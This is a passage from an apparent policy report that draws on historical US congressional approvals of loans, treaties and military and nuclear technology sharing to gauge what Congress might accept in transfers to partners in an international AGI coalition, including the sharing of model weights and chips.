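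Britain received the money and kept its main promise by making sterling convertible in July 1947. Other countries then exchanged so many pounds for dollars that Britain lost almost $1 billion in a month, and it suspended convertibility in August. The condition had helped win support for the loan in Washington, but meeting it used up about a quarter of the money. In 1957, Congress had to approve an amendment that let Britain postpone up to seven of its annual payments, and the House did so by only 218 to 167, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 85th Congress > House > Vote 28* (1957). Britain made its last payment in December 2006.

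### The Marshall Plan

By the time of the sterling crisis, the administration was preparing a much larger transfer. Secretary of State George Marshall had proposed in June 1947 that European countries draw up a joint recovery plan for the United States to support. Sixteen of them first estimated that they would need about $28 billion over four years. American officials told them Congress would never accept that much, and the Europeans cut their estimate to about $22 billion. In December, Truman asked Congress for $17 billion.

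Republicans now controlled both houses, and Vandenberg chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He persuaded the administration to take the $17 billion out of the bill and request $5.3 billion for the first year only. He also insisted on a new agency led by someone from business, because many Republicans distrusted the State Department. Truman appointed Paul Hoffman, the Republican president of the carmaker Studebaker. These changes gave sceptical legislators more control over the money and did the Europeans little harm, apart from making aid in the later years less certain.

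The Economic Cooperation Act contained benefits for several American industries. At least half of the goods bought in the United States had to travel on American ships, if enough ships were available at market rates. A quarter of the wheat had to be shipped as flour, which gave work to American millers. When the United States had a surplus of a farm product, the programme generally had to buy that product there. The wider bill also included aid for China's Nationalist government, which many Republicans cared about more than Europe. All of these were domestic side payments, and some raised the cost of each ton that reached Europe.

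The administration's case for aid had also changed. When Truman welcomed the vote on the British loan in 1946, he stressed trade and denied that the agreement was directed against any other country (Truman Library, 1946). In 1948, the administration mainly argued that poverty would help Communists take power in Western Europe. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia that February made this argument far more persuasive, and Communists might also win Italy's election in April.

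The Senate passed the bill in March by 69 votes to 17, and the House by 329 to 74. Truman signed it on April 3, less than four months after his request. The dispute over funding then moved to the appropriations committees, where House Republicans tried to make the first year's funds last for fifteen months. Congress eventually let the president spend them within twelve months if he thought it necessary.

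The United States provided about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan by the end of 1951, mostly as grants. This was less than Truman had requested but more than three times the size of the British loan. Britain alone received around $3.2 billion. The programme cost nearly 5 percent of one year's American output, which would be roughly $1.5 trillion today. That is well above the $580 billion that Congress might have to appropriate for Forethought's project, so Congress has approved transfers on the necessary scale at least once.

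It is hard to tell how much the purchasing and shipping rules contributed. The American economy already produced much of what Europe needed, and many members would have voted for the aid without the rules. The margins suggest that fear of communism mattered more. But the rules gave shipping companies, millers and farmers a reason to defend the programme when it needed new funding each year.

### The Law of the Sea Convention

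In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect metal-rich lumps from the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's territory. Developing countries wanted a share of the profits and the technology, since only a few rich countries could do the mining. The United States was initially receptive. In 1970, Richard Nixon proposed that coastal states share revenue from part of the seabed, and in 1976 Henry Kissinger offered to help finance an international mining enterprise and supply it with technology. The Defense Department mainly wanted guarantees that its ships could pass through straits and other countries' waters.

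Ronald Reagan was much less willing to make concessions for those guarantees. In January 1982, he listed the changes he needed to support the treaty. One was that it should be likely to win the Senate's consent, which he said ruled out compulsory transfer of private technology. He was telling the other governments what he thought the Senate would reject. He probably shared the Senate's objections, so his statement doesn't show how much more he would have conceded if the Senate had let him.

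Negotiators did not change the draft UN Convention on the Law of the Sea enough to satisfy President Reagan. The convention set up an International Seabed Authority and required mining companies to sell technology to the authority's mining enterprise on fair commercial terms if the enterprise could not get it on the open market. Countries that joined would also finance the enterprise's first mine. Under a separate provision, coastal states would pay for oil and minerals taken from their continental shelves more than 200 nautical miles from shore, starting at 1 percent of the value in the sixth year of production and rising to 7 percent in the twelfth. In April 1982, the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and did not sign.

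After the Cold War, the other parties accepted most of the American objections to the treaty's seabed mining rules. A 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the enterprise. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and let groups of countries on the council block decisions. The agreement left revenue sharing from the outer continental shelf in place. Bill Clinton signed it and sent the treaty to the Senate that October.

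The full Senate has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Republicans won control in the November 1994 elections, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up. After he retired, the committee approved the treaty unanimously in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, with support from George W. Bush, the Navy and the oil industry. Senate leaders did not bring it to the floor either time. Supporters tried again in 2012, but 34 Republican senators said they opposed it, which left at most 66 votes for a treaty that needed 67.

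The opponents objected to paying royalties to an international body and letting it decide how to distribute them. They could also argue that the United States already had most of what it wanted from the treaty. Its navy relies on the navigation rules as customary law, which applies without ratification. In 2023, the government published the limits of its extended continental shelf, an area of about a million square kilometres, and in 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under an American law from 1980. Although the other parties had removed the most unpopular transfer, senators who saw little disadvantage in staying out had no reason to accept the rest.

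This case matters for an AGI coalition because it combined know-how, revenue shares and votes in one treaty. A treaty that dropped the know-how, the equivalent of model weights, could still fail ratification if it promised foreigners a share of revenue.

### Votes in the International Monetary Fund

Emerging economies had complained for years that they had too few votes in the IMF for their size. They gained leverage during the 2008 financial crisis, when the IMF needed more money. In 2010, its members agreed to double their permanent contributions, called quotas, and to shift more than 6 percent of the total to emerging and developing economies. China's voting share would rise from under 4 percent to about 6 percent, mostly taken from the shares of European and some oil-producing countries.

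American negotiators had designed the deal with Congress in mind. The American voting share would fall only from 16.7 to 16.5 percent, which was enough to keep the veto over major decisions. The United States would pay its larger quota by moving about $60 billion from a credit line that Congress had already approved for the Fund, so its total commitment would barely change. The administration therefore had a good case that it was giving up almost nothing.

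The members aimed to complete the reform by October 2012, but because of the same veto, part of it could not take effect without US approval. The Obama administration waited until 2013 to ask Congress for approval. House Republicans disliked the Fund's lending to Europe and argued that moving the money into the quota would put it at greater risk. In March 2014, the Senate voted 78 to 17 to take up a bill that combined the reform with aid for Ukraine. In return for accepting the reform, House Republicans wanted the administration to delay new tax rules for political non-profit groups. The White House refused, and Senate Democrats dropped the reform so that the aid could pass.

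Congress approved the reform in December 2015 as part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, which passed the House by 316 to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33. In return, Republicans won a requirement that American officials push for the repeal of an exemption that the Fund had created in 2010 to lend to Greece. The Fund repealed it the following month. The reform took effect in January 2016, more than three years late.

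The delay gave emerging economies another reason to build institutions of their own. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain joined in 2015 over American objections. China might have created the bank anyway, because it wanted more influence than the reform offered. Still, partners waiting for Congress to approve their voting power in an AGI coalition would also have time to improve their alternatives to it.

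### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The project grew out of a 1985 proposal by Mikhail Gorbachev to Ronald Reagan. The United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, later Russia, wanted to share the cost of the machine rather than build one alone. ITER is a closer precedent for a joint AGI project than the other four cases because its members contribute to a common technical goal and share the knowledge the project produces.

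The partners spent most of the 1990s on a design that would have cost around $10 billion. Congress was cutting the American fusion budget and would not pay to extend the design work, so the United States left after the first phase ended in 1998. The others continued and produced a smaller design at about half the cost. George W. Bush announced in 2003 that the United States would rejoin the talks. His administration seems to have thought that Congress would support a modest share of the cost, spent mainly at home. An energy law authorised American participation in 2005.

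Seven members signed the agreement in November 2006. Europe, as host, took on about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the other six, including the United States, took on about 9 percent each. They would provide most of their shares as components, so American companies and laboratories would do much of the work that Congress paid for. Members other than the host could withdraw only after the first ten years, and would still owe their share of the construction cost.

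The ITER agreement took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress provided $10.7 million of the $160 million that Bush had requested for the year, under 7 percent. Members were trying to finish a spending bill within Bush's own limit on the total, and a foreign reactor was easy to cut, though they had not turned against ITER in particular. This was involuntary defection, since Bush had wanted to pay.

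Funding recovered but remained unreliable. By 2014, the Energy Department expected the American share to cost about $4 billion, up from an early estimate of $1.1 billion, and several senators wanted to stop paying. The Senate's spending bills for 2016 and 2017 included nothing for ITER, but the House supported it, and the final sums were $115 million for 2016 and $50 million for 2017. The United States also fell behind on its cash payments to the central organisation while American firms kept making parts. One of them, General Atomics in California, built the modules of the reactor's central magnet, and ITER announced in April 2025 that the sixth and last was complete.

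American underfunding was only one of ITER's problems. Other members also delivered late, and poor management and manufacturing defects added years to the schedule. But the American record shows that a country can underfund a multi-year promise even when the law authorises it and much of the money is spent domestically.

### What went with approval

| Case | Main transfer | Approval needed | Time to approval | Delivery |
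|---|---|---|---|---|
| British loan | $3.75 billion loan | Both houses | 7 months | Full amount |
| Marshall Plan | About $13 billion, mostly grants | Both houses, with new funds every year | Under 4 months from Truman's request | About three-quarters of the $17 billion requested |
| Law of the Sea | Shares of revenue, and at first technology | Two-thirds of the Senate | None since 1994 | None |
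| IMF reform | Votes for emerging economies | Both houses | 5 years | In full, over 3 years late |
| ITER | Components and some cash | Both houses, with new funds every year | Authorised before signing | Late and irregular |

The size of the transfer doesn't explain these results. Congress approved the most expensive one fastest and took five years over a reform that hardly changed the American commitment, which is the opposite of the pattern a fixed dollar limit would have produced.

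Legislators' expectations of what would happen without a deal fit the record better. In 1948, they could imagine Communist governments in Paris and Rome. By contrast, the United States could use the seas without joining the convention, and the IMF could continue lending without the reform. A failed vote on ITER would slow a reactor that was not due to produce results for many years. If this pattern held for AGI, a president would do better to persuade Congress that going it alone was dangerous than to negotiate a slightly cheaper offer.

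Spending the money at home probably helps a transfer win approval, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient in these cases. Congress approved the British loan even though Britain could spend the money anywhere, and it underfunded ITER even though much of the work was American. ITER's benefits went to a few laboratories and firms, whereas the Marshall Plan bought wheat, cotton, tobacco and machinery from much of the country. An AGI coalition that bought only advanced chips might have as narrow a base of support as ITER had.

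Approval rules mattered most for the Law of the Sea. The 34 senators who opposed it in 2012 were enough to block a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, but not a bill that needed 60 votes, if the other 66 senators had supported it. The British loan passed the Senate by 46 votes to 34 and would have failed as a treaty. The Marshall Plan would have passed under either rule.

Congress rarely accepted terms exactly as negotiators had written them, except in the British case, where changing them would have reopened the talks. Republicans got a business-led agency in 1948 and a change to IMF lending rules in 2015. Neither concession reduced the benefits to foreign partners much. But legislators' demands can be harder to predict when they are unrelated to the agreement, as when House Republicans wanted to delay tax rules in 2014.

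### The offers nobody made

Five cases are too few to separate these causes. Comparing the British loan with the Marshall Plan doesn't separate them either, although the two involved many of the same people and were only two years apart. In that time the Soviet threat had grown, the loan had failed to solve Britain's problems, and the administration had changed both the form of the aid and its presentation. Any of these could account for much of the Marshall Plan's larger margin.

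Like the House votes on aid, these cases are a selected group, because some proposals never reached a vote. American officials rejected the $2 billion grant to Britain in 1945 before Congress saw it, so nobody knows how Congress would have voted. The Soviet Union asked for a $6 billion loan in January 1945, and the administration never sent Congress a bill for it. In August 1944, the American and British governments signed an agreement to manage the world's oil supply, but American oil companies opposed it so strongly that Franklin Roosevelt withdrew it from the Senate.

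Officials could also avoid a vote on a particular country. In the 1940s, the State Department believed that Congress would rather give general lending authority to a body such as the Export-Import Bank than legislate for each borrower. Its officials had also found that lowering the interest rate for one country brought "irresistible pressure" to lower it for all others. A generous offer to one AGI partner could likewise become the minimum that the next would accept, so a leader might refuse a transfer that Congress would have approved.

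The offers missing from the record make Congress look more generous than it is, but if negotiators are too cautious, they will request less than Congress would approve. The Marshall Plan's majorities suggest that Congress might have authorised more in the plan's first year, although the later fight over appropriations suggests that it might not have appropriated the money. Asking for more was more clearly risky in the case of the British loan. Keynes told the Lords that during his three months in Washington, Congress had rejected, rewritten or put aside every important measure the administration proposed. Some British ministers had wanted to refuse the American terms and wait for a better offer, but the Senate approved the loan by a majority of only twelve, so Britain might well have ended up with nothing.

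## Past cases: sharing military and nuclear technology with allies

In 1945, while Keynes was negotiating an American loan, Britain also wanted the knowledge to make atomic bombs and run reactors. Sharing it would have cost American taxpayers almost nothing, and Franklin Roosevelt had promised it in writing. Congress approved the loan within a year, but Britain did not get a full exchange of atomic knowledge until 1958. Partners in an AGI coalition might also care more about technology than money, and American legislators have often been more reluctant to share technology than to give money.

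### Atomic weapons and Britain

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and each country promised not to use the weapon against anyone without the other's consent. In September 1944, the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides decided to end it.

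Neither document went to Congress. Members knew that British and Canadian scientists had worked on the bomb, because the governments had said so in August 1945, but they did not know what Roosevelt had promised. For years American officials could not find their own copy of the 1944 document, which someone had filed with naval papers.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946, prohibited exchanging information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also made weapons information strictly secret. While senators worked on the bill, Canada announced that it had found a Soviet spy ring, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed uranium samples to the Soviets from a laboratory in Canada. The senators turned a section on spreading information into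 one on controlling it. Many leading American scientists had worked in secret during the war, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* suggests that this made peacetime controls seem less unacceptable to them.

In 1952, Churchill showed the Quebec Agreement to Brien McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. By Churchill's account, McMahon said there would have been no act if he had seen the agreement earlier. He may have been being polite, since Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were furious when they learned in 1947 that the agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In January 1948, Britain gave up the veto and a large part of its claim to uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for information on a few subjects. Britain was in a weak position to refuse because Vandenberg's committee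 was about to consider the Marshall Plan.

The administration was also less willing to share than its promises implied. In November 1945, Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation", but the following April, before the act passed, he refused to help Britain build an atomic plant. This was therefore only partly a case of involuntary defection.

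Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, in 1949, made Washington more interested in working with Britain, but talks between the two countries collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre who had worked on the American bomb, confessed early in 1950 to spying for the Soviets.

*Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission to share some secret data with other countries, but not weapon designs, if the president approved and the commission informed Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Little sharing followed. According to minutes archived by ICAAD, the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, told its scientific advisers that Britain now ran full background checks on new applicants and had agreed to check everyone already in its programme. Dean still thought exchanges "would be very difficult" in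 the atmosphere of the time.

A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let allies learn enough about American weapons to plan and train for their use. In July 1958, Congress also allowed the exchange of weapon designs, but only with a country that had already made substantial progress on its own. Under the U.S. Code, the ally must also be making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. Only Britain qualified, having tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The two governments signed an agreement on July 3, 1958, that took effect a month later.

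The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 finally prompted action. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was in Washington within three weeks, and Dwight Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. The Soviet threat had been obvious since at least 1949, but by 1957 Britain also had its own weapons, so American designs would mostly save it money. Building the bomb had made Britain less dependent on a deal, and it meant the United States would give away less by sharing.

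Under a similar rule for AGI, partners could receive model weights only after training comparable models themselves. Most partners could never qualify, and the rest would have a reason to start the rival projects that a coalition is supposed to make unnecessary. The general prohibition remained after the dispute with Britain ended, and the U.S. Code still forbids exchanging secret atomic data with other countries outside the exceptions Congress has listed.

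### The FS-X fighter

Japan originally wanted to build its next fighter alone. Under American pressure, it agreed in June 1988 to develop the aircraft, the FS-X, with the United States, basing it on the American F-16. Japan would pay for the development, and the deal was worth about $8 billion in total. Dunn and Brooks (1989), in *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal*, warned that last-minute opposition in Washington threatened the agreement. Japan needed to start awarding contracts by the end of March, when its fiscal year closed.

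The opponents were mainly worried about trade. Senator Jesse Helms called the project a "training ground" for a Japanese airliner industry, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Representative Mel Levine of California thought the United States would be better off if Japan built the plane alone, saying in Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter* that "even their going their own way would be less harmful." Giving American companies a larger share of the work would probably not have won him over, because he objected to Japan learning how to do it.

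George H. W. Bush reopened the terms before sending the deal to Congress. In *The President's News Conference* of April 28, Bush (1989) said the two governments had reached new understandings. American companies would get about 40 percent of the production work, and the United States would restrict access to sensitive computer source code. Congress then voted on the project several times.

| Date in 1989 | Question | For | Against |
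|---|---|---|---|
| May | Senate committee: reject the project | 8 | 9 |
| May 16 | Senate: approve the project | 52 | 47 |
| May 16 | Senate: add conditions | 72 | 27 |
| June 7 | House: adopt the Senate's text | 262 | 155 |
| June 7 | House: pass the resolution | 241 | 168 |
| September 13 | Senate: override the veto | 66 | 34 |

The committee's vote cut across party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Narrowly Backs U.S.-Japan FSX Fighter Deal*. On May 16, senators voted on the project and on conditions proposed by Robert Byrd of West Virginia, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House Opposes New FSX Limits* reported. At least 25 senators supported both. The conditions called for a ban on transferring critical engine technology when the two countries negotiated production and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Voices Shock Over Efforts to Change FSX Pact*, a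 guarantee that American companies would get 40 percent of the production contracts. Bush had already announced roughly that share, but many senators evidently wanted a firmer commitment.

Bush (1989) vetoed the resolution on July 31, arguing in *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Bill Prohibiting the Export* that it was unnecessary and partly unconstitutional. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 175*. An override would also have required a House vote. The House vote recorded in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 73* had fallen 32 votes short of two-thirds, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) noted that some members had voted no because they thought the restrictions too weak.

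The project went ahead, and the aircraft, now called the F-2, entered service in 2000. Japanese companies did about 60 percent of the manufacturing and American companies did the rest. Because the United States had withheld the source code for the flight controls, Japanese engineers wrote their own. This delayed the project and made it more expensive for Japan, but its engineers also learned how to manage without American help.

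Japan did not become a rival in airliners. Mitsubishi, which built the F-2, later spent years on a regional passenger jet and cancelled it in 2023. The American conditions may have had little to do with this, because selling an airliner requires safety certification and a worldwide repair network, which a fighter programme does not provide. Know-how about training AI models would be much easier to turn into a competing business, because a partner company could use it to offer the same services to the same customers. Commercial objections to sharing it would therefore probably be stronger than they were to the FS-X.

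### The ban on exporting the F-22

Critics of the FS-X won majorities in both houses for their conditions, but they needed two-thirds to override Bush's veto. Eight years later, Representative David Obey of Wisconsin avoided this problem by getting Congress to prohibit foreign sales of a new fighter, the F-22, before any president had proposed such a sale.

In a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), Obey pointed out that the United States had sold about 1,700 F-16s abroad, and that supporters of the F-22 were citing those sales as a reason to spend $80 billion to $100 billion on something better. If the country also sold the F-22, he argued, taxpayers would have to pay for another fighter ten years later. The House agreed, without a recorded vote, to ban F-22 sales. The ban became law in the U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1998* (1997), which stopped officials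 from using the act's funds to approve or license a sale of the F-22 to any foreign government, with no exception for allies such as Britain.

Japan wanted the F-22 anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) sets out the arguments for and against a sale. Exports could have kept the production line open. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, estimated that 3,351 of its employees worked on the F-22, and suppliers may have employed another 25,000. Japan had no record of reselling American technology, but its military personnel had leaked secret data about Aegis, an American naval weapons system, in 2002. Some Americans also saw Japan as an economic rival that might use the technology in commercial products. Other countries might also ask for the F-22 if Japan got it.

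According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Representative Kay Granger, whose Texas district included Lockheed's aeronautics division, persuaded the House to lift the ban in 2006, but House and Senate negotiators restored it. Obey himself conceded that year that "times may have changed" (Hebert 2008), but he did not think they had changed enough. In 2009, Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Defense Daily that he favoured sales to countries such as Japan but would not try to lift the ban in the coming year's bill.

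Congress kept the ban even though a large exporter, the House and an influential senator had all favoured sales at some point. This was partly because the ban was already in the law each year, so its supporters only had to prevent a change.

Export also faced practical obstacles. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan* that the aircraft had not been designed for export and making a version safe to release would be expensive. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2013 still contained the ban, though it allowed studies of an export version, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). By then the production line had closed. Japan bought the F-35 instead, and in 2022 it joined Britain and Italy to develop a stealth fighter without the United States. Japan had other reasons for this, including work for its own industry,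 but it had also learned from the F-22 ban that depending on American permission was risky.

A member of Congress could write a similar sentence about frontier model weights. It would publicly limit what the president could offer, which might help in negotiations with some partners but would rule out a deal with any partner that would join only in return for weights.

### AUKUS

In September 2021, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had previously shared its nuclear propulsion technology for submarines only with Britain, under a 1958 agreement. The partnership, called AUKUS, also covers other advanced military technology. Under a plan announced in 2023, Australia would buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option for two more, and later build a new class with Britain.

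Congress authorised the sale of up to three submarines to Australia in the defence act of December 2023. At least 270 days before each transfer, the president must certify, among other things, that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. That could be difficult because American shipyards have been building a little over one Virginia-class submarine a year, about half the rate needed to supply both navies. The condition resembles the GAIN AI Act's priority rule for American chip buyers, except that it applies to a close ally.

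Republican senators led by Roger Wicker held up the authorisation in 2023 while pressing for more shipyard funding. Congress provided about $3.3 billion for the submarine industry the following spring, and Australia promised another $3 billion to help expand the capacity that limited what the United States could sell it. AGI partners could similarly pay for American power plants or data centres in return for access to models, and the president could then tell Congress that the deal would leave American users no worse off.

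### Licence-free trade and its conditions

Sharing technology under AUKUS also required changes to arms export licensing rules, which had delayed cooperation even with close allies. George W. Bush's administration agreed on exemptions with Britain and Australia in 2003, but leaders of the House committee responsible for the law refused to change it. In 2007, the administration signed treaties with both countries, which needed only the Senate's consent. The Senate consented in 2010, but companies made little use of the treaties because the rules were so restrictive.

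The 2023 defence act created a broader exemption. To qualify, each country had to show that its export controls were comparable to American ones and that it offered the United States a similar exemption. In 2024 Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply controlled technology to most foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. The State Department (2024) drafted its rule that May, before it had decided whether the two allies qualified. It approved them in August, and the exemption in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) took effect on September 1.

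The exemption covers only approved users in the three countries, and technologies on an excluded list still need a licence. The list includes many missile technologies, although Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) reports that officials removed certain flight control systems for unmanned aircraft from it. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* reports that officials also dropped a proposed requirement for users to obtain a certificate promising not to pass on the most sensitive equipment.

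The State Department estimated that the list would keep about 18 percent of British and Australian licence requests outside the exemption (PolicyRisk, *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*). The department will review the list every year for the first five years. The final rule also allows some re-exports involving the partners' armed forces, but only below the values at which the government has to notify Congress (DLA Piper, 2026).

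The 18 percent figure is a share of all requests, not weighted by importance. An AGI coalition could exempt nearly everything its members wanted to exchange, such as safety research and engineering data, and still exclude model weights. A president could truthfully describe that as almost free trade in AI technology, even though a partner that joined for the weights would not get them.

### Leaks, rivals and common enemies

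In the atomic negotiations, the Nunn May and Fuchs spying cases did far more to set the limits on sharing than any estimate of how secure British laboratories were on average. If someone stole model weights from one partner's data centre, legislators might well restrict transfers to every partner.

Partners can reduce the fear of leaks by adopting American-style controls, but this is slow and can be politically difficult at home. Britain introduced background checks but still waited years for a full exchange. Canada had long had an exemption from American arms licensing, but the State Department cut it back in 1999 over concerns about goods reaching other countries. It restored much of the exemption in 2001, after Canada tightened its rules. An AGI partner might similarly have to vet its researchers and restrict foreign students' access to laboratories before Congress would consider a transfer.

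Controls do little to ease the fear of creating a competitor, since a partner can keep every secret and still sell a rival product. Work shares ease part of this fear by giving American companies some of the business. An equivalent rule in an AGI coalition might let partners use a model for their own public services but not sell access to it abroad. The rule would reduce the transfer's value to partners, but perhaps by less than withholding the model would.

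A common enemy helped win approval in 1958 and probably helped AUKUS, since concern about China had grown in both parties. In 1989, when the Soviet threat was fading, senators paid more attention to Japan's industry than to its help against the Soviet Union. But a common enemy was not enough to get Japan the F-22, even though Japan faced China and North Korea. A threat gives legislators a reason to strengthen an ally, but it also makes them more anxious about losing the technology. Britain and Australia also offered bases, long experience of sharing intelligence and, in Australia's case, cash for shipyards, all of which may have mattered.

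Among Forethought's eight partners, Congress has the longest record of approving transfers of the most sensitive US technology to Britain, but Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands control more of the chip supply chain. If the pattern in these cases holds for the proposed AGI coalitions, Congress may approve the least technology sharing with the partners the United States most needs. Four cases are too few to establish this, and Japan has tightened its secrecy laws since it asked for the F-22.

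### What a leader can take back

A seller of aircraft keeps some control because the buyer depends on future deliveries. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution. It could not recover them afterwards, but it refused to sell Iran spare parts, and many of the aircraft stopped flying. In 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and refused to deliver the jets Turkey had ordered.

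Knowledge of how to build a bomb is harder to take back, but it takes time to use. British scientists brought much of this knowledge home from the Manhattan Project, and Britain still needed seven years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. A partner that received model weights could run them the same day if it had enough suitable chips. It could also copy them, and because the United States would still have its own copy, a theft might go unnoticed. Refusing to sell the partner more chips would limit how widely it could use the model but would not stop existing copies from running.

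Hosted access is at the other extreme, since the operator can withdraw it within minutes. This protects the leader but lowers *λ*, the value of each unit of a transfer to the partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 2 a year for ten years, or 20 in total. If the partner sees a 10 percent chance each year that the leader will end access for good before the year begins, the expected value falls to:

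2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 11.7

So *λ* is about 0.59. To give the partner an expected value of 5, the leader has to get access worth about 8.5 approved.

A copy of the weights avoids this risk but goes out of date. If newer models made the copy half as useful each year, it would be worth 2 in the first year, 1 in the second and about 4 over the ten years. The partner would then choose hosted access to the latest model unless it thought the chance of losing access was about one in three or higher each year. AGI could change this completely, because the partner might use its copy to develop better models. The partner would also be most likely to lose access during a dispute with the United States, when it might need access most.

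AUKUS includes a compromise between these extremes. Australia will receive its submarine reactors as complete, welded units with enough fuel for the life of the vessel, so it can operate them without opening them or making fuel. An AGI coalition could likewise put weights in tamper-resistant computers on a partner's territory, or split an encrypted copy between members as Forethought proposes. Legislators would have good reason to demand stronger proof of security than for a reactor, because weights extracted once could be copied any number of times, while breaking into a reactor would yield only that reactor's fuel.

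The leader could also wait to hand over a model's weights until it had a much better model of its own. Waiting would lower the risk and might make the transfer easier to approve, but the older model would be worth less to the partner. Obey's objection would apply here too, because the United States would have to keep spending to stay ahead of the technology it had given away.

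## Chips and AI models for allies: the record of 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to an AGI coalition so far is Pax Silica, a group of countries the United States brought together to secure AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kazakhstan, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members have no plan to build AGI together, but many would be obvious candidates for a joint project.

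### What Pax Silica offers

Members can invest together in AI projects. They also get help with buying American AI products, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a "concierge" service. Neither benefit involves cash, model weights or votes, and much of the value goes to the United States. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds, while others contribute minerals, engineers or chip factories.

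Members' companies have gained little from the related American AI Exports Program because they appear ineligible to join the groups that assemble its packages. In February 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios announced an initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American AI industry, but the Commerce Department did not mention it in its guidance the following month. Letting foreign companies into the packages would have been a transfer, since some of the orders would otherwise have gone to American suppliers.

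Pax Silica needed no ratification because it is non-binding and its benefits require no new American law. A 2022 law requires the executive branch to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress but doesn't give Congress a vote on them. A president can therefore create a coalition like this quickly, but the next president and the other members can ignore it just as quickly.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then joined China's rival AI framework. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, describes a letter that American officials drafted to the 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI, telling them to choose between the United States and China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. In August it was unclear when they would send the letter or whether they would change it first. A country that has received little from Pax Silica would lose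 little by choosing China, so the United States may have to offer more if it wants exclusive commitments.

Two of the most important partners, the Netherlands and Taiwan, also take part in Pax Silica without having signed it. The Dutch have declined repeated American invitations to sign. One reason may be that members are under pressure to coordinate their export controls, while the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, as Eastland reported. Taiwan's reason may be its unusual diplomatic status more than any dissatisfaction with the terms.

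### Four export bills and their effects on allies

Congress has also considered threatening ASML's sales to get Dutch cooperation. The threat is part of the MATCH Act, one of four bills that mainly target China but would also affect American allies.

| Bill | Main effect on China | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Cuts off advanced chipmaking equipment | They must adopt matching controls or face American ones |
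| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks the most advanced chips and lets Congress stop licences for others | Trusted American companies can install chips there more easily |
| Chip Security Act | Makes smuggled chips easier to trace | The advanced chips they buy must be trackable too |
| Remote Access Security Act | Restricts the use of advanced chips over the internet | Their data centres may lose Chinese customers |

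Two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators sponsored the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. The bill would give American officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to stop the sale of certain chipmaking equipment to China. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps. If an ally still refused, the Commerce Department would impose American controls on equipment from that ally's companies. The bill would let the department claim authority over foreign products with any American content.

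The sponsors wrote that the best approach was a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives". Officials would have to brief Congress on possible incentives within 90 days, but the section on diplomacy doesn't provide money for any.

A threat like this can replace a transfer. In the earlier two-country example, B could get 10 by staying out and needed a transfer of 5 to join, so a ratification limit of 4 made a deal impossible. If the leader can reduce B's payoff from staying out to 6, B needs a transfer of only 1. With a transfer of 4, B would join and have 9 in total, which is less than the 10 it could get before the threat.

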